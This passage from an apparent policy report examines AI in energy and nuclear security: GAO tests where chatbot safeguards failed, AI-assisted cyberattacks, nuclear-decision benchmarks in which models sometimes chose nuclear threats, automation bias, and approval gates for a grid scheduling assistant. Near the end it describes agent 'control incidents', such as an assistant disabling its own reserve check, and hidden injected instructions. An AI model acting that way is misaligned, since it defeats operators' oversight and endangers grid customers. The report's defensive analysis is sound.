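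The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and setting off alarms did not count against the agents. A real control network may also contain old or unusual equipment that rarely appears in the models' training data. However, some small utilities have hardly anyone watching their networks, so the absence of defenders is sometimes realistic.

Attackers already use AI, though there is little public evidence of its effect on energy companies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic described the targets as technology, financial and chemical companies and government agencies, and did not mention energy companies.

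A year later, the FBI warned on 13 November about attackers who use an AI-driven program, originally made for security testing, to automate several stages of a cyberattack, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* (2026). The FBI listed energy among about ten affected sectors and said that AI let attackers go from the first intrusion to privileged access in less than three hours. The article names no energy company, and privileged access to an office network does not in itself let an attacker control a generator. GAO also noted reports that AI had helped with a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and with the planning of a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, but neither targeted energy infrastructure.

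People have attacked the grid successfully without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without electricity. These attacks are part of the baseline for measuring what a model adds, but they don't show how many people would try, or succeed, with a model's help.

### Do the tests overstate the danger?

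People who think such tests overstate the danger can cite much of this evidence. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, and its investigators were professionals. Someone with a viable plan would still have to obtain equipment, avoid the police and carry out the attack. Building a nuclear explosive would also require nuclear material, which makes such an attack even harder.

Others argue that the tests understate how much AI models could help an attacker. GAO's staff used ordinary accounts and got results within 12 hours, while a real group could spend months, combine several models and train a downloadable one on specialist documents. Models also keep improving after a test. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot cannot go to the store for an attacker, but he expects AI agents to take over more of the work. In nuclear tests, a model's refusal to answer may also hide information it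 could provide, so testers need a version without safeguards.

Both sides are partly right because they are addressing different questions. GAO's tests are good evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could fail, but weak evidence that the chatbots made an attack much easier. A single hacking test is more likely to understate the danger within a few months, as the British results did. A written test on nuclear weapons probably overstates what a small group could achieve, but it could understate the benefit to a government that already has the material and wants to save its engineers time.

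A controlled study could settle some of the disagreement about the grid. Volunteers would plan a disruption to a fictional network, half of them with help from an AI model, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which volunteers had used it. If half the volunteers without AI produced a viable plan and 70 percent of those with AI did, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should also record how long each person took, because saving weeks of work is useful to an attacker even if the final plan is no better.

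### The design basis threat

A nuclear plant must be able to defeat an attacking force that the NRC calls the "design basis threat". The public part of the NRC's rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider and can use automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The details, such as the number of attackers, are secret. The NRC tests each plant's guards with a mock attack at least once every three years. The government, not the plant's owner, is responsible for defeating an attack by an enemy state. DOE sets a separate threat for its own sites, including the weapons laboratories.

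GAO's findings give no obvious reason to assume a stronger adversary. A chatbot that helps an amateur plan an attack brings that person closer to the trained team the guards already prepare for. It may increase the number of groups that could attempt an attack, but the design basis threat specifies what an attacking group can do, not how many such groups exist. If the NRC required more guards whenever a new model produced a better plan, owners would pay for protection against skills the rule already assumes.

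Changing the current definition would make sense if AI gave attackers an ability it doesn't cover. For example, a small group might become able to disrupt the computers of several plants while attacking one of them, which would delay outside help. The NRC would want evidence from a realistic test or an actual attack before adding such an ability to the rule.

AI can also make a defence too slow even if the definition of the threat stays the same. Suppose a site's staff check their security logs once a day, and AI cuts the time an intruder needs to gain privileged access from three days to three hours. Before, the staff would check the logs at least three times during the intrusion. Now, if the intrusion begins at a random time, there is only a one-in-eight chance that they will check the logs within those three hours. American plants isolate their most important control systems from office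 networks, so the intruder would not reach the reactor's controls this way, but might learn the guards' schedules or the location of nuclear material. The owner could monitor the logs continuously, whether or not the NRC changes its definition of the threat.

Electrical substations have no design basis threat. NERC's standard CIP-014 requires owners of the most important substations to assess the physical threats to each site, prepare a security plan and have it independently reviewed. The standard does not cover most substations. Because owners make their own assessments, an owner might assume that an attacker would not know which equipment matters most, which is no longer a safe assumption after GAO's tests. NERC could require owners to assume that the attacker has a competent plan, and to show how quickly they could restore power if the attack succeeded.

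## Using AI to judge foreign nuclear and energy capabilities

How well a government protects its plants and networks depends partly on what it believes other states can do. Its analysts try to work out, for example, whether a foreign reactor is running or how soon a damaged refinery will produce fuel again. AI tools now help them search satellite images and trade records, translate documents and draft summaries.

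IAEA inspectors can count the civil nuclear material that a country has declared, but finding a secret plant is much harder. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA has no comprehensive, independent way to find one and depends on tips from intelligence agencies. Some countries have accepted only a basic safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors so little access that the IAEA does not report whether these countries have undeclared facilities.

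### Searching images, trade records and camera footage

Maxar, a satellite company, collected about 80 terabytes of images a day in 2024, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024). Analysts cannot view all of these images, so they use neural networks to pick out places worth examining more closely.

*OGNet* (2020) describes a network that searches aerial images for oil refineries. In testing, it found every refinery, and three out of four of its detections were correct. When the researchers ran it across the United States, it marked 1,902 places. Manual review found 114 refineries and 336 petroleum terminals among them, and about three-quarters were neither. The network also found only 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases. Most of the false alarms, like false flags on chatbot conversations, occur because the tool is looking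 for something rare.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) reports a similar result from a search of south-east China. In testing, the neural networks scored above 99 percent on a measure that penalises both missed sites and false alarms. The wide-area scan then produced 354 candidate sites, among which the real ones ranked 63rd on average. Checking 354 places is still far less work for an analyst than searching half a province.

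Trade records can show a country buying equipment for a secret plant. In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) tried a method on a similar problem, the smuggling of ozone-depleting chemicals. The software grouped 100,000 records by value and weight, checked for odd prices per kilogram and vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. The method doesn't need confirmed cases of smuggling to learn from, which would be an advantage in nuclear trade. But a high priority means only that a shipment is unusual, and a careful smuggler can avoid looking unusual on price by declaring an ordinary one.

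The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, also keep cameras inside nuclear sites to record what happens between inspections. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that Euratom is introducing to sort this footage. Inspectors train a separate model for each camera. In one case, the tool cut the events that needed close review over six months from 700 to 11.

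The centre, the European Commission's science service, says without giving a miss rate that the tool still spots everything that matters. If five of the 11 events were real movements of nuclear material and the tool caught all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent because the sample is so small. A deliberate diversion might also look unlike any movement in the training footage. Participants in an IAEA technical meeting recommended penalising missed events during training, which makes a tool flag events more readily but also produces more false alarms.

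Newer tools let inspectors search footage by typing a description. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a training exercise liked this feature, but their approval does not show how often the search misses relevant footage.

### How the tools can mislead

Machine learning works best with many confirmed examples. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses it to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The organisation has many examples of both, since countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests and earthquakes happen every day. There are fewer confirmed examples of secret nuclear plants, because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and few of their early facilities appear in modern satellite images.

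Researchers therefore train models on substitutes. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022), at Idaho National Laboratory, began with known American nuclear power plants, and *Using Game Engines* generates artificial images of imaginary sites. Larson and Laffite (2022), in *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery*, point out that models built to detect buildings in cities are harder to apply to nuclear sites, where buildings vary more in size and type.

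The observed state may also be trying to deceive the analyst. American power plants stand in the open, often beside large cooling towers. The Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007 had no cooling tower, and its builders had hidden its shape behind plain outer walls and a false roof. A model trained on American plants might well have labelled it a warehouse. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites deliberate concealment as one reason automatic detection remains difficult. Besides hiding facilities, states can use generative AI to fake photographs and documents.

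Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong conclusion. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, separate the performance of the model, the signature and the user. Suppose a model recognises steam above a cooling tower 97 percent of the time, but steam is visible on only 80 percent of the days when the reactor runs. The tool will detect about 78 percent of running days (0.97 × 0.8), and even a perfect model would detect only 80 percent.

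A model's mistakes can also mislead the person using it. Gastelum's team at Sandia asked volunteers to find a perfectly formed letter T among similar shapes. Without help, they noticed the T 74 percent of the time when it was there. Correct hints from a model raised the rate to over 90 percent, but when the model missed the T and marked something else, the rate fell to about 68 percent. The size of the effect may differ for satellite analysts because, unlike the volunteers, they are experts.

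Language models can also invent sources. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, calls such "hallucinations" an inevitable feature of current generative AI. A model that retrieves documents and cites them is easier to check, but in intelligence work the reader of a summary may not have clearance to open the cited report. Someone with clearance must then confirm that the cited report exists and supports the claim.

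A language model's answer may also favor whatever the analyst already assumes. The model may produce equally persuasive memos from the same file when one analyst asks for evidence that a factory is enriching uranium and another asks for evidence that it is civilian. Asking both questions every time would at least expose the problem.

### Five reports, one mistranslation

Analysts trust a conclusion more when several sources agree, but agreement means little if the sources share an error. Imagine a foreign factory whose invoice lists twelve centrifuges. The machines separate cream from milk, but a language model translates the word as "gas centrifuges", which enrich uranium. Five reports follow:

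1. A trade analyst reads the translation and reports that the factory has bought enrichment equipment.
2. An imagery analyst asks the model about a new hall at the factory. The model retrieves the translated invoice from the agency's files and answers that the hall probably houses gas centrifuges.
3. An energy analyst asks why the factory is using more electricity, and the model gives enrichment as the likely reason.
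4. A science analyst asks for related publications. The model finds a paper on rotating machinery by one of the factory's engineers and describes it as enrichment research.
5. An analyst in an allied country translates the invoice with the same commercial model and reaches the same conclusion.

A minister now reads that five reports from two governments agree and draw on trade data, satellite images, electricity use and scientific papers. The hall, the electricity use and the engineer are all real, but a large dairy would explain them equally well.

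If five analysts each independently made such a mistake 1 time in 10, all five would be wrong together only 1 time in 100,000. If they all repeat the model's mistakes, all five are wrong whenever the model is, as in a common-cause failure at a power plant. Each finished report also goes into the files that the model searches next time, so the model can repeat and reinforce its earlier error.

Intelligence reports that seem to confirm one another can share a single source, a problem that predates AI. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts had about 100 reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. With AI, a shared origin is harder to see because each report can cite a different document. An agency could require every report to list its original documents and the models that processed them.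 A reviewer could then exclude any one original document and check which conclusions the remaining evidence supports.

### Language models on questions of nuclear policy

Analysts must also judge what a state would do with its weapons, and researchers have begun to test language models on this. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports on a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three models played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. There were three full strategic strikes, two of them caused by simulated confusion rather than a model's decision. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, quotes the study's warning that AI could produce "unexpected dynamics" depending on which systems governments deploy.

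The largest test so far is NDM Bench, by the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. *Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026) announced it on 3 December. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis, 25 about arms control, 25 about stopping another state's nuclear programme, and 25 about whether to build nuclear weapons.

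In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model advises the country and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack. The researchers varied the country being advised and sometimes added pressure, such as a remark that some officials favour a nuclear strike. These variations produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

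Because the questions have no correct answers, the researchers counted how often each model chose each option and whether it chose the same one again. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that were nuclear threats or attacks ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Attacks made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose one.

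The answers were often unstable, as these results for the escalation prompts show:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

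An official who asks a model a question only once will not see how much its answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time on some question, an official who asks it five times still has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing that recommendation (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A consistent model can also still recommend extreme escalation. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to choose no escalation, but it also chose nuclear attack more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

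A model's results in one subject did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than most. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. The sentences that added pressure raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a model may be reflecting them.

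### What the benchmark leaves out

Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether 23 percent is high. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the fixed options in a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and every time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 percent of the main arms control answers, perhaps partly because it had to choose between an unconditional yes and a no. Most of the tested versions were about a year old or older when Scale AI announced the results.

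For intelligence work, the main limitation of NDM Bench is that it tests the advice a model gives. An analyst has to decide what is true from conflicting reports, some of which may be lies, while the benchmark's scenarios state the facts in a paragraph, and those facts are always true. A model that never recommended a nuclear threat could still mistranslate the dairy's invoice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, an earlier test with 400 scenarios, also measures a model's preferences and not its ability to weigh evidence. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, an article from CSIS, which co-wrote NDM Bench, argues that national security tests need realistic settings in which an adversary hides its intentions.

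### Analytic standards and the inspectors' rule

American intelligence agencies already have rules against many of these errors. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. It also defines terms of probability, such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Analysts separately state their confidence in a judgement, which depends largely on the quality of the evidence. A companion directive, 206, covers how to cite sources.

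A language model may write "likely, with moderate confidence" because such phrases are common in its training text, without having estimated anything. The analyst should therefore set both the probability and the confidence level, and the source note should describe what the model did.

Another safeguard is to have separate teams produce competing analyses. In 2002, the CIA judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were probably for something else, and inspectors later concluded that they were for rockets. Policymakers gave the dissent too little weight, but it existed because the department had done its own analysis. If both teams had relied on the same AI model's reading of the specifications, there might have been no dissent.

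The IAEA's workshop report says that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. According to Citizen Portal, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has denied that the agency blindly follows the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform". Unlike most intelligence analysts, inspectors can ask to enter a new hall and look at the machines.

That advantage depends on access. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had warned Iran's government in January that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The agency would have needed both even with better image analysis. The rule also protects less than it seems to when a tool decides which footage inspectors see, as with the weld scans at power plants.

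### What an evaluation programme could measure

A programme like the one in S. 4664 could start with calibration. A tool is well calibrated if events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical model that gives war planners a 68 percent probability of a particular Chinese response to the destruction of a naval base on Hainan. That figure can't be checked against past outcomes because the base has never been destroyed.

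Testers can check forecasts against more outcomes if they ask smaller questions, such as whether a reactor will restart within three months or whether a half-finished hall will have a roof by June. If a well-calibrated tool assigns a 70 percent probability to each of 100 such events, between about 61 and 79 of them should happen. With only 20 events, any number from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising, so testers would learn little.

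Testing a model on old cases can mislead, because it may have learned the outcome in training. A model asked today about Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, could repeat the right answer from published accounts without assessing the evidence. Testers would need files on resolved cases whose outcomes never became public, or events that happened after the model's training. Government agencies have such files, but most outside researchers do not. Even these files disproportionately cover programmes that somebody eventually discovered, so good results on them may overstate how well a tool would find undiscovered ones.

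A programme could also measure whether agreement between two models is useful corroboration. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 of 200 past cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about two cases. If both are wrong on 15, an analyst gains little by consulting the second model after the first.

For the last measurement, testers could give analysts a file that contains a false document, such as a mistranslated invoice. Half of the analysts would use the tool, and testers would count how many in each group notice the false document. If 16 of 20 analysts catch it without the tool and only 8 of 20 do with the tool, the agency should not use the tool for that work, however much time it saves.

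## Safeguards, approval and monitoring of a tool in use

An agency can refuse a tool that makes its analysts worse at noticing a false document. Most tools are harder to judge because they usually help but occasionally mislead people. Their owners have to decide what each tool may do, who checks it and when to stop using it.

### Limiting what a tool can do

The simplest safeguard is to use a tool only for advice and leave every action to a person, so that a wrong output cannot directly affect a machine. But this works only if the person notices the error, and experiments with students and airline pilots suggest that people often miss such errors.

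Hard limits, such as a controller that keeps cooling-water flow within a safe range, work even when nobody is paying attention. It is also easier to show that they work, because testers can try both ends of the range.

For the fictional scheduling assistant from the earlier hazard analysis, a simple program could reject any schedule that provides less than the required 10,800 megawatts (MW). But if the program reads the same outdated database as the assistant, it will also count the station that is under repair. A limit also does not help when a tool fails to give a warning, as when a pump monitor misses a fault.

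Isolation keeps an intruder who has taken over a tool from reaching the controls, but people can still carry malware past one-way hardware. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone brought it in on a portable drive. AI agents may also find security gaps on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

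### Working without the tool

An independent fallback, such as the utility's older scheduling software, protects against a tool that stops working or that people no longer trust. The fallback fails if it shares data with the tool or if staff have let it go out of date. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend deciding in advance how people will recognise that they need to step in, how they will take control, and when control can return to the AI. The utility could answer these questions by using the older software one day a week and timing the switch.

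Practised manual operation is the last resort when computers fail or an intruder controls them. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, the utilities restored power within hours by sending crews to substations to close the breakers by hand. A utility that has cut those crews, or no longer trains them, could not do this.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. If control room operators lose skills in a similar way, they could still start a power station by telephone but would struggle to work out which one to start. Drills should therefore make operators build a whole schedule themselves.

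### Checking the supplier, the data and the model

Checking suppliers reduces the risk of buying a tool that already contains a flaw. A buyer can ask who trained the model and on what data, verify the digital signature on each file, and forbid the supplier from making changes without notice. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) requires documentation standards and contractual safeguards when the department buys AI. The letter implements a White House memorandum on unbiased AI, which is a separate concern from whether a model works reliably in operating conditions such as cold weather.

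Signed software can still contain malicious code. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had put malicious code into SolarWinds' network management software before the company signed the update, so checking the signature would not have revealed the tampering. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and DOE was among the agencies that found it on their networks.

Data integrity checks catch inputs that are stale, broken or altered. Reactor operators already compare instruments that measure the same thing. For the assistant, the utility could compare the database of available stations with a signal from each station. This check fails if both come from the same source, for example if the "signal" is a copy of the database entry.

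Counting errors is a slow way to detect drift, in which a tool gradually gets worse. Suppose the assistant produces one schedule a day and 2 percent are unsafe, until an update doubles the rate to 4 percent. A supervisor who investigates after five unsafe schedules in 90 days would have about a 29 percent chance of noticing the change in the first 90 days after the update. Lowering the threshold would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms.

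Watching the inputs is faster, because the tool can warn operators before it makes a mistake if tomorrow's temperature or the pattern of line outages is outside the training data. Input monitoring would miss a change in how customers behave at a familiar temperature, for instance after many of them install heat pumps, so the utility needs both kinds of monitoring.

### Operators who accept wrong advice

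The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that an operator who stops watching a system because it usually works is no longer an effective backup. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, mostly in aviation.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

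Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false automated warning of an engine fire. All of them shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire.

Adding a second person may not help either. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about over-reliance made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed.

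Practice with a faulty tool seems more promising. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated life-support system, a task closer to control-room work, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though their checks were still incomplete.

Changes to the display can help too. Ann Britt Skjerve and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2004 that licensed operators in a Norwegian nuclear simulator worked better with automatic systems when the screens showed what those systems were doing. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before using AI advice, for example by asking them for their own answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than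 when they received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. The task was planning meals, so a utility would need to test the idea on its own operators.

The percentages from students and pilots may not apply to grid operators, who have different training and work under different pressures. A utility can measure its own rate. Airports do something similar by inserting artificial images of weapons into luggage scans and recording how many the staff catch. Planting false advice in a live control room would be dangerous, so the utility would use a simulator and record three things:

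- the share of unsafe recommendations that operators reject in time
- the share of good recommendations that they reject by mistake
- how long they take to decide.

If a crew catches all 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule supports the claim that the crew misses no more than about 10 percent of similar errors.

These measurements matter even when the tool improves. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of which are unsafe, and operators catch 16 of those, so four get through. If the supplier then cuts the unsafe recommendations to five, but operators catch only one because they hardly ever see an error, the number that get through is still four.

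### Seven gates for the scheduling assistant

The table shows the gates the assistant must pass between proposal and daily use. The utility needs certain evidence at each gate, and one bad finding stops the process until someone fixes the problem.

| Gate | Evidence required | A finding that stops the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by consequence | What the assistant can affect, and how quickly | It can send schedules straight to power stations, although the supplier calls it advisory |
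| Assemble a safety case | An argument linking each hazard to a tested safeguard | The independent reserve check uses the assistant's own database |
| Test in a simulator | Crews' results on past storms, line failures and planted errors | Crews accept 6 of 30 unsafe schedules |
| Run beside the existing process | A year of schedules that operators never see | On one cold day, its schedule would have left the grid 300 MW short |
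| Approve within stated limits | Written limits on weather, network conditions and model version | It still gives advice at −12°C, below its approved range |
| Review every model change | The same tests, plus new cases | A new version is better on average but starts a gas station too late in 3 of 40 old cases |
| Withdraw when a limit is crossed | Monitoring records and a rehearsed return to the older software | An unsafe schedule reaches the power stations |

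Sorting comes first because it determines how much evidence the later gates require. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks before giving agents more autonomy. The newsletter TinyFish quotes them as recommending "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Reversibility is a useful test for the grid. Operators can shut down a power station they started unnecessarily, at some cost, but they cannot undo a night that customers spent without heating.

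The safety case should consist of claims that a test could disprove. For example, the utility might claim that the assistant cannot send instructions, that operators reject at least 90 percent of unsafe schedules, and that the older software can take over within 30 minutes. A reviewer would then look for anything that could defeat several of these safeguards at once, such as the shared database.

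In the simulator, crews accepted 6 of 30 unsafe schedules, a failure rate of 20 percent, which is twice what the safety case allows. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 8 to 39 percent. The utility could hide the assistant's schedule until operators have entered their own estimate of the reserve, then test crews again on new cases. It should also test crews without the assistant, since they may make just as many mistakes with the older software.

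The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a testbed at Lawrence Livermore, led by CESER, that checks models for vulnerabilities and suitability for critical energy applications. ExecutiveGov reports that Sage Briscoe, who runs the AI-FORTS research programme, said organisations need to assess whether new software gives attackers another way into a network. A simulator test that covered only accidents would not show whether it does.

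Running the assistant beside the existing process shows how it performs on real data without putting customers at risk. Operators never see the assistant's schedules at this stage, so the utility has to calculate what would have happened if they had followed them, and it learns nothing about over-reliance. A year may also contain too few difficult days. If the assistant produces no unsafe schedules on 360 ordinary days and five extreme days, the utility can claim a failure rate below 1 percent on ordinary days but only below about 45 percent on extreme ones.

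A sensible first approval would therefore cover only ordinary days, perhaps those when the forecast is between −5 and 32°C and no major line is out of service. On other days, the assistant could continue to run with its recommendations hidden. The approval should also include the hazard analysis's requirements that recommendations expire after a fixed time and disappear when a line fails.

Every model change requires the utility to review its approval again. If a review takes three weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the utility would be reviewing almost continuously. It could instead accept two new models a year and handle security patches for the surrounding software separately, since those patches often can't wait six months and usually don't require a new model.

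Staff must be able to withdraw a faulty tool quickly, without waiting for an explanation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, notes that people can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong. It recommends preparing a short-term containment plan before deployment for handling the system in the meantime. For the assistant, the plan could be to return to the older software the same day and find the cause afterwards. The person who can approve the tool should not be the only one who can switch it off, since a night-shift operator may be the first to see the problem.

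### The federal rules for high-impact AI

No general federal rule requires a private utility to pass these checks, but agencies have some comparable duties for their own tools. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on safety, critical infrastructure or several other interests. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if they use its output this way for safety-critical functions of infrastructure. Human oversight does not exempt a tool, which is sensible because people often accept bad advice.

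The Bonneville Power Administration, the part of DOE that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, would have to apply this test to the scheduling assistant, but a neighboring private utility would not.

| Gate | What the federal memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Sort by consequence | A decision on whether the use is high-impact |
| Safety case | An impact assessment, comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency, and a signature from whoever accepts the risk |
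| Simulator | Testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world results |
| Running unseen | Nothing specific |
| Stated limits | A documented purpose, trained operators, suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Model changes | A new assessment after significant modifications |
| Withdrawal | An end to any high-impact use that does not comply |

These practices are a reasonable minimum, but an agency could follow them all without measuring how often its operators accept wrong advice. This may be partly because of where the practices came from. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy that led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One of the practices, for example, is a chance to appeal a decision where appropriate, which helps someone wrongly refused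 a benefit but is of little use to someone in a blackout.

The exemptions are also wide. Pilots of limited scale and duration have to follow the minimum practices only "where practicable". This suits an office chatbot, but even a one-month pilot in a control room could cause a blackout. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency normally has to publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, so these practices do not apply to many of the tools used for warheads and foreign assessments. The memorandum's definition of an agency excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, although the memorandum does cover AI that others use on an agency's behalf.

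### How DOE applies them

The Department of Energy's strategy calls for a graded approach and defines high impact partly by the consequences of failure. Under the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), this approach depends heavily on offices reporting their own tools. Offices use a checklist to decide whether a use may be high-impact, and central staff also ask for it when they review purchases. If an office cannot carry out the minimum practices, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use. The department's AI governance board has to meet only once a year, so it cannot be the body that reviews model updates.

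Some self-reporting is unavoidable because the government has so many uses of AI to classify. Its 2025 inventory lists more than 3,600, up from about 2,133 a year earlier (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*). But an office that wants to keep a tool has a reason to classify it as not high-impact. DOE could check for this by having outsiders classify a random sample of tools and comparing their answers with the offices' own.

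The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a stricter requirement. Since 2 April 2026, nobody covered by the policy may deploy a high-impact generative tool without the chief AI officer's approval. A tool that already has approval needs it again for a new high-impact use. For example, a document search tool approved for old invoices would need new approval before staff used it to look up emergency valve settings. The policy's fast route for pilots also excludes any that involve critical operations. But the policy covers only generative AI, so a non-generative demand forecaster would not need this approval, even if it could leave a city without power.

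Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) describes a tool from the company Dataminr that provides information about incidents around NNSA and other DOE sites. The inventory described the tool as replacing a large team but did not explain how DOE reduces its risks. DOE may have good safeguards that are not in the public record.

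### The incident practices of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for developers, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy AI agents. They address "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. The definition also covers agents that move physical equipment without authorisation.

Most of the scheduling assistant's likely failures would not meet the definition. If it underestimates demand, it has given bad advice but stayed within its rules. If an intruder hides instructions in the assistant's input and it follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the cause is an attack. An assistant that switched off its own reserve check to finish a schedule would meet the definition.

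Utilities could still borrow several of the practices. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers keep agents away from the systems that monitor them, preserve logs that nobody can secretly alter, and investigate similar agents for the same failure. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A utility could do the same with a bad schedule, but replaying only the original day would be too narrow because a supplier can fix one case and leave the underlying weakness.

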